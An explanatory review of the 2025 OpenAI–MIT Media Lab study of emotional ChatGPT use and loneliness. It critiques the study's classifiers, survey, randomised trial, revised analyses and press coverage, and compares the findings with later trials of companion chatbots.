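# OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's 2025 study of emotional ChatGPT use and loneliness

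## What the study asked and what ChatGPT usage records showed

In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a joint study of emotional engagement with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The researchers call such engagement affective use. OpenAI led an analysis of usage records and a survey of users (the platform analysis), and the MIT group led a four-week randomised trial with 981 participants. In an announcement they wrote together, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the two teams said they wanted to know how affective use influences people's social and emotional well-being.

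The question goes back to the testing of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT's real-time voice feature. In the model's safety document, the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI reported that some early testers had said things to it that suggested attachment, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI considered these cases benign, but thought a humanlike voice might lead people to treat the model more like a person. It also thought some users might come to need less human company, which could help lonely people but harm healthy relationships. It promised to study emotional reliance further.

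The project produced two papers. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) covers the whole project, with the platform analysis in full and the trial in summary. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial in detail. Both papers have the same eleven authors, four from OpenAI and seven from MIT. The OpenAI authors analysed the records and consulted the MIT authors on the survey questions, and both groups designed and ran the trial. OpenAI staff therefore worked on every part of a study of their own product.

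Phang and colleagues define affective use as turning to the chatbot for empathy, to manage a mood or to express feelings, rather than for information or help with a task. An affective cue is a sign of emotion in a particular exchange, such as a user asking for comfort or the model calling the user "sweetie". Usage records contain only these cues, so researchers have to infer why people used the chatbot.

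At the time of the study, people could use ChatGPT by typing or through one of two voice modes. In Standard Voice Mode, software transcribed the user's speech, a text model wrote an answer, and more software read it aloud. In Advanced Voice Mode, a single model took in audio and answered in audio, with an average response time that OpenAI put at 320 milliseconds, close to the pace of human conversation. The researchers concentrated on Advanced Voice Mode because they expected real-time speech to draw out more affective use than text. OpenAI now describes Advanced as "the previous real-time Voice experience" and offers a newer option named Live. By OpenAI's count, more than 150 million people a week now use voice or dictation in ChatGPT.

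Emotional well-being is too broad to measure whole, so the researchers settled on four outcomes, each an average of answers to a published questionnaire:

- Loneliness is the feeling of isolation, on an eight-item scale scored 1 to 4.
- Socialization is contact with family and friends, scored 0 to 5. Here a higher score is better.
- Emotional dependence is the sense of needing the chatbot and distress at being without it, scored 1 to 5.
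- Problematic use is compulsive use with harmful consequences, scored 1 to 5.

Fang and colleagues measured loneliness and socialization separately, which lets them distinguish feeling alone from being alone. They measured all four outcomes in the trial. OpenAI measured none of them in its platform analysis, which used what people typed or said to ChatGPT and a separate short survey.

### How the classifiers work

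The team had a language model label the conversations, and nobody at OpenAI read them. The model used 25 prompts, referred to here as affective classifiers. Five broad ones check a whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and potential dependence. Of the twenty more specific ones, twelve cover the user's messages (for example, seeking support or preferring the chatbot to people), six cover the model's messages, and two cover exchanges between user and model, such as adopting a title like "girlfriend" or "husband".

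Each specific classifier is tied to one or more broad classifiers and runs only if at least one of them returns a yes. Otherwise, the system skips the specific question and records a no. This saves a great deal of computing because many conversations have little emotional content, but it also means the system doesn't count cues that the broad classifiers miss.

One of the specific classifiers, for example, looks for pet names. A language model receives a stretch of conversation with one message marked and must answer yes, no or unsure to whether that message involves "the use of a pet name (e.g. 'honey', 'sweetie', 'baby')". General instructions tell it to ignore fiction that the user wants help writing, and to lean towards no when a message is too short to judge. In the sample that Phang and colleagues print, a user calls ChatGPT a best friend and the chatbot replies "Neat!", which contains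 no pet name.

Pet names are easy to spot, but other labels are broader than their names suggest. "Affectionate Language" also covers appreciative language, and one of its listed indicators is "Thank you for being here". "Distress from Unavailability" includes frustration when the chatbot fails to do what the user wanted, so a user who was only irritated could be counted as dependent. The loneliness gate looks broader still, and its results are not a count of lonely people. Among the power users whose survey answers Phang and colleagues could match to their conversations, it was positive in 57% of conversations even for people who strongly disagreed that ChatGPT was a friend, and in about 73% for people who agreed.

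The team checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples but published no error rates for this set. They treat the results as descriptive statistics about patterns of use and warn against relying on any single label. They also released the prompts, so other researchers can test them.

Long conversations cause a particular problem. In the standard procedure the classifier examines each message, and one yes anywhere marks the whole conversation. Suppose it wrongly says yes to 2% of messages. A conversation of five messages then has about a 10% chance of a false label, and one of fifty messages has about a 64% chance. Phang and colleagues propose a correction. If a conversation has N messages, m of them flagged, and K is the length of a standard conversation, the adjusted score for any conversation of at least K messages is

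1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the chance that a random draw of K messages includes at least one flagged message. With K set at ten, a single flag in a fifty-message conversation scores 0.2 instead of 1.

When the team applied the correction to the trial's conversations, the pattern across light and heavy users stayed much the same, though the heaviest users' scores fell relative to the others. Nearly all the published results use the uncorrected score. For the platform records, the researchers put each whole conversation into one query, so the arithmetic above does not apply exactly. But a longer transcript still gives the model more chances to find something, so length alone could explain some of the gap between heavy and ordinary users.

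The privacy design is easy to defend, but it meant that nobody could settle such doubts by reading the flagged conversations. The automated process returned only category labels and kept no conversation text. The team used an internal identifier to link a power user's labels across days and to their survey answers, and linked it to no other metadata. The team also reasonably chose not to experiment on ordinary users, because they believed people should opt in to any experiment on their emotional well-being.

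The best figure for the study's size is over 3 million conversations, though some accounts give 4 million. The version of the paper on OpenAI's site gives over 4 million in its abstract, but in the body Phang and colleagues write of "over 3 million" and roughly 36 million classifications. The later version gives over 3 million in both places, and the researchers do not explain the change. The MIT Media Lab's page for the paper still carries the old abstract, so the 4 million figure continues to circulate. The "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions" in OpenAI's announcement probably refers to the 36 million classifications, about twelve labels per conversation, rather than to a larger set of conversations.

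### The two groups and the survey

Starting in the last quarter of 2024, the team assembled two groups of Advanced Voice Mode users. Power users were people who, on at least one day, ranked among the 1,000 who sent the most messages in that mode. They stayed in the group for the rest of the study, so it grew over time. Control users were a random sample of people who used Advanced Voice Mode, so they do not represent ChatGPT users in general.

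This design is a sensible way to find rare behaviour, but it assumes, as Phang and colleagues acknowledge, that affective use and heavy use go together. Someone who types to ChatGPT about a divorce for ten minutes each night would never enter the power-user group, and the records cannot show how many such people there are.

In mid-November 2024 OpenAI offered both groups an eleven-question survey and received 4,076 responses, 2,333 from control users and 1,743 from power users. For ten of the questions, users rated their agreement with a statement on a five-point scale. The percentages below combine "agree" and "strongly agree", using Phang and colleagues' breakdown.

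| Statement | Power users | Control users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I consider ChatGPT to be a friend | 42.3% | 32.3% |
| Talking with ChatGPT is more comfortable than face-to-face interaction | 41.2% | 37.3% |
| ChatGPT has supported me in coping with difficult situations | 45.2% | 41.3% |
| I can tell ChatGPT things I don't feel comfortable sharing with others | 57.7% | 56.1% |
| I will feel upset if the voice changes significantly | 36.1% | 26.1% |
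| I will feel upset if I lose access for a period of time | 64.5% | 61.6% |

Phang and colleagues call the differences between the groups small, and most are, except for the ten-point gaps on friendship and on a change of voice. The high figures in the control group stand out more. Nearly a third of the randomly sampled voice users who answered called ChatGPT a friend.

The survey was voluntary, and people who felt warmly about ChatGPT may have been more likely to fill it in. It also appeared only as a pop-up on the website. Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on mobile devices, and people who used it only on their phones never saw the survey. The percentages describe thousands of volunteers and can't be extrapolated to the 400 million people who were then using ChatGPT each week.

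### What the labels showed

Before the main analysis, the team ran the classifiers on a separate set of 398,707 anonymised conversations from October and November 2024, covering text and both voice modes. Most classifiers were triggered 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. Standard Voice Mode, the older system, scored slightly higher than the real-time Advanced Voice Mode, the reverse of what would be expected if real-time speech drew out the emotion. Phang and colleagues suggest that people had not yet got used to the new mode. They explain the broader gap between voice and text by self-selection, meaning that people who want an emotional conversation choose to have it aloud. The trial, which assigned people to voice or text, gives that explanation some support because it did not clearly reproduce the gap.

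In the main analysis, power users triggered every classifier more often than control users did. They triggered a few, including the one for pet names, more than twice as often.

The researchers then narrowed the power users to the about 6,000 who held more than 80% of their conversations in English. They calculated the share of each user's conversations that triggered each classifier, and ranked users by that share. For most classifiers, most of these power users had no conversations that triggered it, or fewer than about 1%. The share rose only among the top tenth of users, and passed 50% for a small number of them.

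OpenAI summarised the platform analysis by calling emotional engagement rare in real-world usage. That is a fair description of conversations, and it is the analysis's most solid finding, since it holds even in a group the researchers picked for heavy use. But a behaviour that is rare across all conversations can still appear in most of one person's, which is why the researchers urged others to study the extremes instead of the average. The analysis also doesn't give a single count of emotionally engaged users, because the team ranked users separately for each classifier. The users ranked highest for seeking support may not be those ranked highest for pet names.

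Users who had written custom instructions, which tell ChatGPT how to respond to them, showed much the same spread of cues as users who had not. So the users with the most cues do not seem to have ranked highest simply because they had used custom instructions to make ChatGPT more affectionate.

For about 400 power users, the team could compare survey answers with the classifiers' labels for their conversations. People who strongly agreed that ChatGPT was a friend sought support in 21.4% of their conversations, against 10.8% for people who strongly disagreed. The contrast was sharper in ChatGPT's own language. It used a pet name in 11.2% of conversations with people who strongly agreed and in 0.8% with people who strongly disagreed, and it expressed affection in 15.9% against 4.3%. ChatGPT may have used this language unprompted to encourage attachment, but it is equally possible that people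 who think of it as a friend ask it for nicknames, or speak warmly and get warmth back. The records cannot separate these explanations. The individual percentages are also shaky because the 400 people were spread over five possible answers, though the overall agreement between survey answers and conversations is some reassurance that the classifiers pick up something real.

The survey's last question, the one closest to the worry about isolation, asked whether ChatGPT had changed people's desire to interact with others. Support-seeking appeared in 20.7% of conversations among those who reported an increased desire and in 8.5% among those who reported a decrease. This pattern would not be expected if confiding in a chatbot simply made people lose interest in others, but the comparison is small and based on self-reports, so it is weak evidence either way.

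Finally, the team followed power users over about three months. For each person with at least 14 days of use, roughly the top half of the group, they calculated the daily share of conversations that triggered a classifier and fitted a straight line to it. The line was flat or sloped down for most of these users and sloped up for a small group.

The flat and falling lines are only mildly reassuring, because people entered the group on a day of exceptionally heavy use, and some decline afterwards would be expected whatever the chatbot did. Phang and colleagues note that enrolling people this way may bias the results, since the records leave out the period before someone became a heavy user. For users whose cues increased, the team could not tell whether the cause was the model's behaviour or something in their lives, such as a bereavement or a move. OpenAI did not measure loneliness at the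 start or end of the period, so nobody can tell from these records whether people in any of the groups became lonelier.

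## The four-week trial and its revised results

The trial measured what the usage records could not show, including whether people became lonelier. The researchers recruited 2,539 people through CloudResearch, an online recruitment service, gave each a new ChatGPT account and asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They paid $100 to each of the 981 people who finished.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine conditions, which crossed three ways of using ChatGPT (text, an engaging voice, or a neutral voice) with three kinds of topic. They switched Advanced Voice Mode off for the text group. For both voice groups, they switched it on and added a few sentences to the model's standing instructions. They instructed the engaging voice to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and to reflect the user's emotions. They instructed the neutral voice to be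 "formal, composed, and efficient" and to restrain its emotions.

In three of the nine conditions, participants got a personal prompt each day, such as "Help me reflect on my most treasured memory." In another three, they got practical prompts, such as ones about saving money, and in the three open-ended conditions they talked about whatever they liked. Counting only people who finished, the groups averaged 109 members, and the smallest had 99.

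After a pilot with about 100 people, the researchers pre-registered two questions, filing them before the trial began. The first was whether an engaging voice leads to different levels of loneliness, socialization, emotional dependence and problematic use than text or a neutral voice. The second was whether personal conversations lead to different levels of these outcomes than non-personal or open-ended ones. The trial's best-known result, about how long people chose to use ChatGPT, falls outside both questions, which are about conditions the researchers assigned.

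### Weak points in the design

The trial had no group that went without a chatbot. On average, participants were less lonely at the end than at the start, but they also had less contact with family and friends. ChatGPT may have caused either change, but so may the time of year or a month of answering questions about their feelings. Phang and colleagues say they would add a group without AI if they ran the trial again. Researchers can use the trial to compare versions of ChatGPT, but not to determine whether using ChatGPT is better or worse for people than not using it.

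The dropout rate is also a problem, since about 61% of the people recruited are missing from the results. To count as finishing, participants had to fill in the main surveys, miss no more than three daily surveys in a row, and hold at least ten conversations in their assigned mode. Random assignment makes groups alike at the start, but people may then leave for reasons related to their group. Someone who hates talking aloud to a computer could easily finish in the text group but fall short of ten spoken conversations in a voice group. This is plausible because nearly 70% of those who finished had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before the study. The similar sizes of the nine groups are somewhat reassuring, but they don't show that the same kinds of people stayed in each.

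The trial had two smaller limitations. Participants assigned to voice could also type, because the researchers could not turn text off, and this probably blurred the difference between voice and text. The researchers measured loneliness and socialization at the start, but did not measure emotional dependence and problematic use until the end of week one. The starting scores for those two therefore include any attachment to ChatGPT that people formed in the first few days.

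### The March 2025 analysis

In the version of the trial paper published in March, Fang and colleagues used regressions to predict each person's score at the end of the four weeks. Leaving out the terms for age and gender, and treating voice as a single mode, the model for voice looked roughly like this:

final score = a + b × starting score + c × voice + d × usage + e × voice × usage

"Voice" is 1 for someone in a voice group and 0 for someone in the text group, and "usage" is a person's average daily time minus the average for all participants. The coefficient c is the difference in final score between voice and text for people with average usage. In the text group, d is the link between usage and the final score, and e shows whether the gap between voice and text grows or shrinks as usage rises.

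At equal usage time, people in both voice groups reported significantly less loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use than people in the text group. This advantage faded with longer use, especially for the neutral voice. Heavier users of the neutral voice socialized significantly less and had more problematic use than comparable text users.

The results for topics were harder to interpret. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones were associated with more loneliness but less dependence and problematic use, and these differences also faded with longer use. In *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, a May 2025 commentary, Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues objected to the choice of comparison group. People in the open-ended group could also talk about their feelings, which makes the group a poor baseline for judging the effect of personal conversation. They recommended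 using the non-personal group instead. They read the March charts as showing that loneliness, dependence and problematic use all worsened more steeply in the non-personal group than in the personal one, though the difference was significant for only one of the three. The objection is a good one, and it shows that the March findings on topics could easily change direction with a different baseline.

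The March paper's other main result was that, across all conditions, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end of the study, showed more problematic use, and socialized less.

### How large the usage association is

Fang and colleagues standardised usage before running the regressions, so the usage coefficient gives the change in score for each standard deviation of daily time, not for each minute. The standard deviation measures how widely people's usage varied. The paper doesn't report it, but the intervals in its appendix imply it was about 2.7 minutes.

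For loneliness, the coefficient is about 0.035. Suppose one person uses ChatGPT for 5 minutes a day and another uses it for 15. Their usage differs by 10 minutes, or about 3.7 standard deviations, so the model predicts a gap of

3.7 × 0.035 ≈ 0.13 points

on the 1-to-4 scale. As the score is an average of eight answers, moving one answer by one step changes it by 0.125. The predicted gap between the two people is thus about one step on one question. Someone who took the coefficient to be per minute would get 0.35 points, nearly three times too much.

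Even the comparison of 5 and 15 minutes a day is weakly supported, because very few participants can have averaged close to 15. The mean was 5.32 minutes, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. The regression line is based mostly on people who used ChatGPT for about 2 to 8 minutes a day, so it can't be extended to someone who talks to a chatbot for three hours every night.

Participants' initial loneliness mattered far more. Ophir and colleagues point out that its coefficient was 0.877 in the March regressions. They call the trial's effects uniformly small and doubt that most would matter in practice, which seems right at least for loneliness.

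The other three outcomes give more reason for concern. Phang and colleagues sorted participants into tenths by total usage, with about 98 people in each, and looked at how scores had changed since the first measurement. In the heaviest tenths, socialization fell and emotional dependence and problematic use rose, all by statistically significant amounts. They report no such result for loneliness. The correlation between usage time and the change in socialization was −0.217, so usage accounts for a little under 5% of the variation in how people's socialization changed. The link is modest, but hard to dismiss as noise in a sample of 981.

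It is a little odd that the headlines focused on loneliness, since the results better supported a headline about socialization or dependence. Bloomberg's story, one of several that Ophir and colleagues cite as examples of the early coverage, was titled "OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness."

### The October 2025 analysis

Fang, Liu and colleagues substantially revised their paper on the trial on 2 October 2025. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), found no significant effects of the assigned conditions. It no longer reported an advantage of voice over text or differences between personal and other conversations. People who chose to use ChatGPT more still had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

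The trial therefore did not detect a difference on either pre-registered question, which is weaker than showing there is none. The three modes averaged about 327 people each, and by the usual rule of thumb, a simple comparison of two groups that size reliably detects only differences of about a fifth of a standard deviation or more. Adjusting for starting scores makes the test more sensitive, but people in the voice groups could also type, which makes it less so. The trial could have missed a small effect of voice, or one that takes longer than four weeks to appear.

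The conditions changed the conversations, which makes it more informative that the researchers found no clear sign of an effect on well-being over the month. When Phang and colleagues ran their classifiers on the trial's transcripts, they found more emotional cues from the engaging voice than from the neutral one, but no matching rise in the participants' own messages. More surprisingly, ChatGPT's replies in the text group set off the classifiers more often than its replies in either voice group. Among people who could choose their topics, those with the engaging voice were also the most likely to make small talk.

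Participants became less lonely on average, but the trial had no comparison group against which to judge that fall, and the October analysis did not find an advantage for the engaging voice. Both points weaken the argument Ophir and colleagues made in May that the trial's main lesson was the average fall in loneliness, especially with the engaging voice.

### Why the two analyses could differ

The most important difference between the two models is how they treat usage time. The March model controlled for it, in effect comparing voice users with text users who had spent the same number of minutes with ChatGPT. The primary October model left usage time out and compared everyone in one group with everyone in another.

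Controlling for usage can mislead when the assigned condition itself changes usage. In the trial, the text group averaged 4.35 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice group and 6.16 for the engaging voice group.

Suppose, as an invented example, that neither voice nor time spent with ChatGPT affects loneliness. Everyone starts out equally lonely, but half the people in each group then have a bad month, which makes them lonelier and leads them to talk to ChatGPT for two minutes longer each day. Voice conversations run two minutes longer than text ones for everybody.

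| Group | Kind of month | Minutes per day | Final loneliness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | Good | 4 | 2.0 |
| Text | Bad | 6 | 2.4 |
| Voice | Good | 6 | 2.0 |
| Voice | Bad | 8 | 2.4 |

Average loneliness is 2.2 in both groups, which is correct because voice has no effect here. But among people who used ChatGPT for six minutes a day, the text users had a bad month and scored 2.4, while the voice users had a good month and scored 2.0. Comparing only these people makes voice seem to reduce loneliness by 0.4 points. Adjusting for starting loneliness doesn't remove this error, because everyone started at the same level.

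The same thing may have happened in the March analysis. The bias would make the groups that used ChatGPT more look better than they were, which is the right direction to explain the change. The March coefficient was about 0.013 points of loneliness per minute, and the voice groups used ChatGPT 1.2 to 1.8 minutes a day more than the text group, so the bias would give voice a very small false advantage of about 0.02 points. The March effects were also small, so this could explain part of the change, though perhaps not all of it.

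The way the researchers measured time could have added to the problem. They had exact lengths for voice recordings but not for typed conversations, so they estimated both from the gaps between messages. They counted the whole gap if the next message came within a minute, and 15 seconds if it took longer. Three minutes spent typing out a problem at work would thus count as 15 seconds. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that the method tends to underestimate usage and may do so more for text. If it does, a text user with the same estimated time as a voice user was probably the heavier user. Because heavier use went with worse scores, this would again make text look worse than it was. The undercount might also account for some of the difference in usage between the groups.

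A third possibility is that the software counted each person five times in one of the March regressions. The table lists 981 observations but 4,896 degrees of freedom, which should be close to the number of observations minus the number of coefficients. With nine coefficients, that would be 972, but the printed figure is exactly 981 × 5 − 9. If each person was counted five times, the standard errors are too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, and a result would have to be more than four printed standard errors from zero to be significant, instead of about two. This is an inference from the printed numbers, but an error of that size could easily make small, uncertain differences appear significant. The correlation between usage and socialization does not depend on that table, and its reported significance is what one would expect from 981 people.

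The October result was partly anticipated in the March paper, where models that tracked participants' scores from week to week showed no significant effects of the conditions. The findings about voice came from regressions that included usage time. For the pre-registered questions, the October analysis is the better guide because it compares the randomly assigned groups and doesn't depend on how long people chose to talk.

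The joint paper still reports the March findings. In it, Phang and colleagues write that users of both voice modes had better emotional well-being than text users when usage is held fixed. Confusingly, they add in the same sentence that the difference "largely goes away when taking usage duration into account." They probably mean that the advantage shrinks among heavier users. Their abstract on the Media Lab's website still describes the effects of voice as "highly nuanced" and influenced by people's initial emotional state and total usage.

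MIT Media Lab's summary post for general readers, *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, also links personal conversations to greater loneliness. It makes a stronger claim about non-personal conversations, which it says "tended to increase emotional dependence," especially with heavy use. But the trial paper's page on the same website now has the October abstract, which reports no significant effect of either type of conversation.

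## Does heavy use make people lonelier?

The trial cannot settle this question. Across all its conditions, people who spent more time with ChatGPT finished the month lonelier and saw less of their family and friends, but at least three explanations fit that pattern. Later studies suggest that lonely people turn to chatbots more, and that daily personal conversations with a chatbot can make people lonelier.

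One explanation is that chatbot use displaces human contact. This makes more sense as a loss of motive than a loss of time, because the five minutes a day in the trial is too little to crowd out much time with friends. But talking through a bad day with ChatGPT for a few minutes could be enough to make someone feel less need to call anyone. The Stanford researcher Yutong Zhang, in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, calls AI companionship a "social snack", a short-term fix for loneliness that lacks what people need in the long run.

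Alternatively, lonely people may use chatbots more because they have fewer people to talk to. Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start of the month, which weakens this explanation but does not rule it out, because one questionnaire on one day measures loneliness imprecisely. Of two people who gave the same answers on day one, the one who was actually lonelier would probably talk to ChatGPT more and also score higher for loneliness on day 28.

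Something else may also increase both heavy use and loneliness. For example, a person who loses a job in the second week of the study has fewer colleagues to see, more free time and plenty to ask ChatGPT about. Usage and loneliness would then rise together even if neither affected the other. Adjusting for starting scores would not correct for this, because the job loss came later.

Random assignment usually rules out explanations like these, but the researchers randomised only the mode and the topic. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and let them choose whether to use it for longer. To test whether heavier use makes people lonelier, they would have had to randomly assign some people to five minutes a day and others to, say, thirty.

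The trial indirectly tests the effect of heavier use, because it randomly assigned people to voice or text and the voice groups used ChatGPT a little longer each day. But at the rate implied by the March coefficient, the extra time would have made them only about 0.02 points lonelier, a difference far too small for a trial of this size to detect. The lack of a difference in loneliness between the voice and text groups is therefore not evidence that extra use is harmless.

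### How the press reported it

Many headlines presented the correlation as causal. Vice's was "People Who Use ChatGPT Too Much Are Becoming Emotionally Addicted to It," as listed on MIT Media Lab's press coverage page, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being in ChatGPT*. Engadget's *Joint studies from OpenAI and MIT found links between loneliness and ChatGPT* had the subheading "Higher chatbot usage translates to higher loneliness, according to MIT." Fortune hedged a little more by using "might" in its headline, *ChatGPT might be making its most frequent users more lonely* (Nolan, 2025).

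The body of Gizmodo's *Lonely People Are Even Sadder After Using Chatbots, Research Finds* is more careful than the headline, and notes that people who felt lonelier after heavy use tended to be lonely beforehand. But it wrongly states that OpenAI gave the usage records to MIT for analysis.

Other writers inferred causation in the opposite direction. New Atlas reported the correlation and concluded that lonely people are more likely to seek emotional connection with bots. Platformer's columnist drew the same conclusion in *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*. That may well be true, but the trial does not establish causation in either direction.

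The researchers were more cautious than either camp. "These are correlations from a preliminary study," Jason Phang of OpenAI told Platformer. In a Bloomberg story reposted by MIT Media Lab, Cathy Fang of MIT warned against concluding that more use necessarily harms people. She pointed out that the study had not controlled the amount of use as a main factor and had no comparison group without a chatbot.

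Platformer quoted three of the study's authors and no outside researcher. The outside commentary by Ophir and colleagues followed in May.

### Studies that followed people for a year

Researchers who survey the same people repeatedly can at least see which change comes first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months and asked how often they used chatbots socially, such as for company or advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% of participants reported such use in each of the four surveys, according to Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness* (2026).

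The answer depended on the measure of loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use then felt more isolated. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected also went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

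Both measures support the idea that lonely people turn to chatbots, but only one supports the idea that chatbots make them lonelier. The difference may come from how the measures work. Folk and Dunn describe the broader one as more stable, so it is less likely to change within four months. A single question can detect a change more easily, but its results are also noisier. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution, and only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys.

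Folk and Dunn also tested part of the third explanation by asking about breakups, new relationships, house moves and becoming a parent. Hedrih reports that none of these events predicted a rise in chatbot use. The breakup result is the most useful, because people tended to feel less connected four months after a breakup but still did not use chatbots more. This counts against breakups as a hidden cause of both loneliness and chatbot use. It does not rule out events the survey didn't ask about, or a bad fortnight that ended before the next survey.

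The best direct evidence for displacement comes from *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to fictional and user-made characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, the more engaged users spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. One of the six items on the well-being scale was about loneliness.

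The size of this path is modest. One standard deviation more of chatbot use went with 0.17 standard deviations less time in company, and each standard deviation of time in company went with about 0.14 of well-being. Multiplying the two gives

0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02 standard deviations

of well-being lost through reduced contact.

A bigger problem is that Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only at the second survey, alongside chatbot use and well-being. They would have found much the same figures if people who already saw little of others had turned to Character.AI. Chatbot use at the first survey did not directly predict well-being a year later, after they accounted for earlier well-being and later use. The study is consistent with displacement but can't show that it happened.

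### Trials that assigned people to a chatbot

Chatbots seem to reduce loneliness in the very short run. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a series of experiments. Knowledge at Wharton reports that one 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic bot reduced loneliness significantly, about as much as talking to a person did. A bot prompted to be useless had no effect. The benefit also appeared when people chatted for 15 minutes a day for a week. Erik Hermann, a marketing professor who commented on the work in Stanford Social Innovation Review, called the effect "momentary relief".

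Longer trials have been less encouraging. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants sent in screenshots as proof, and 155 finished. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or on a social health scale covering belonging and satisfaction with time spent with others.

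But the trial had 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. It would almost certainly have missed an effect as small as the ones discussed here.

One difference was that the Replika users reported a stronger wish for company, support and someone to talk to than the word-game players did, both after one week and after two. The gap had gone by day 21. The early gap fits poorly with the "social snack" idea, which implies that talking to a chatbot should reduce the wish for company.

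The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal. Coldness or lack of use probably doesn't explain the chatbot's result, because the researchers had told it to listen and express care, and PsyPost reports that students in both texting groups exchanged an average of eight to ten messages a day.

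In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a trial much like OpenAI and MIT's, with about twice as many people. They assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, that they had adjusted internally to encourage a relationship with the user more or less strongly. Participants talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

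The eager versions had no detectable effect on a combined measure of loneliness and social connectedness. The 95% interval ran from −0.02 to 0.10 standard deviations, so any effect of the chatbot's manner over a month is probably small. This makes the October 2025 null result for voice style more believable. But people who used the eager versions were 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and they were more interested in seeking AI companionship in future.

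Kirk and colleagues also had 1,506 people talk to the model just once. They did not randomise people between the single session and the full month, so comparing the two groups to test the effect of the amount of use has the same weakness as comparing heavy and light ChatGPT users.

The largest of these trials found harm. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked a random half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual, a comparison group that the OpenAI–MIT trial lacked. The people who had the conversations became lonelier and less satisfied with life than the control group, reported more depressed feelings and ate more dinners alone. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, the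 sample was 12,365 people, and those who had the conversations also spent less time with friends and family, even though they rated the conversations as pleasant.

The people asked to have the conversations were chosen at random, so earlier loneliness or a bad month cannot easily explain the result. This result is the best evidence so far that regular use of this kind can make people lonelier. The effect may still be small. In the registration *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), Fréget and colleagues calculated that their trial could detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. That is less than a third of the difference the OpenAI–MIT trial could reliably detect in a simple comparison of two modes or two topics, so that trial could have missed the same effect.

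It is also unclear how much of the harm came from the chatbot. Participants had to raise something personal every day, and Louis Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some AI conversations may "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination". Writing about one's troubles every day might do the same, and the control group had no such exercise. Kirk and colleagues found a hint of this, as people they assigned to emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

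The French trial increased personal conversation, not total time. Someone who spends hours a day having ChatGPT write code is also a heavy user, but none of these trials tested whether more use of that kind makes people lonelier.

### Whom people want to talk to

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, examined a different outcome for the 981 people in the OpenAI–MIT trial. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose a human, so they could say yes to both. Overall, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The shift depended heavily on the topic the researchers had assigned.

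| Assigned topic | Would choose AI: before | After | Would choose a human: before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

People in the personal group moved significantly further towards AI and away from humans than people in the non-personal group. The open-ended group also moved significantly further towards AI than the non-personal group, but not significantly further away from humans.

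Random assignment should have made the groups similar, but at the start 31.6% of the personal group favoured AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. With about 327 people in each, chance would produce a gap that wide only a few times in a thousand. Selective dropout is a likelier cause, because people who dislike telling an AI about their lives had more reason to leave the personal group. Shi and colleagues report that missed daily tasks accounted for 644 of the 1,558 people missing from the results, more than any other reason. Their finding probably holds, because they adjusted for starting preferences and the personal group both started highest and rose the most. But the gap is a reason for caution about every comparison between topics in this trial, including those on loneliness.

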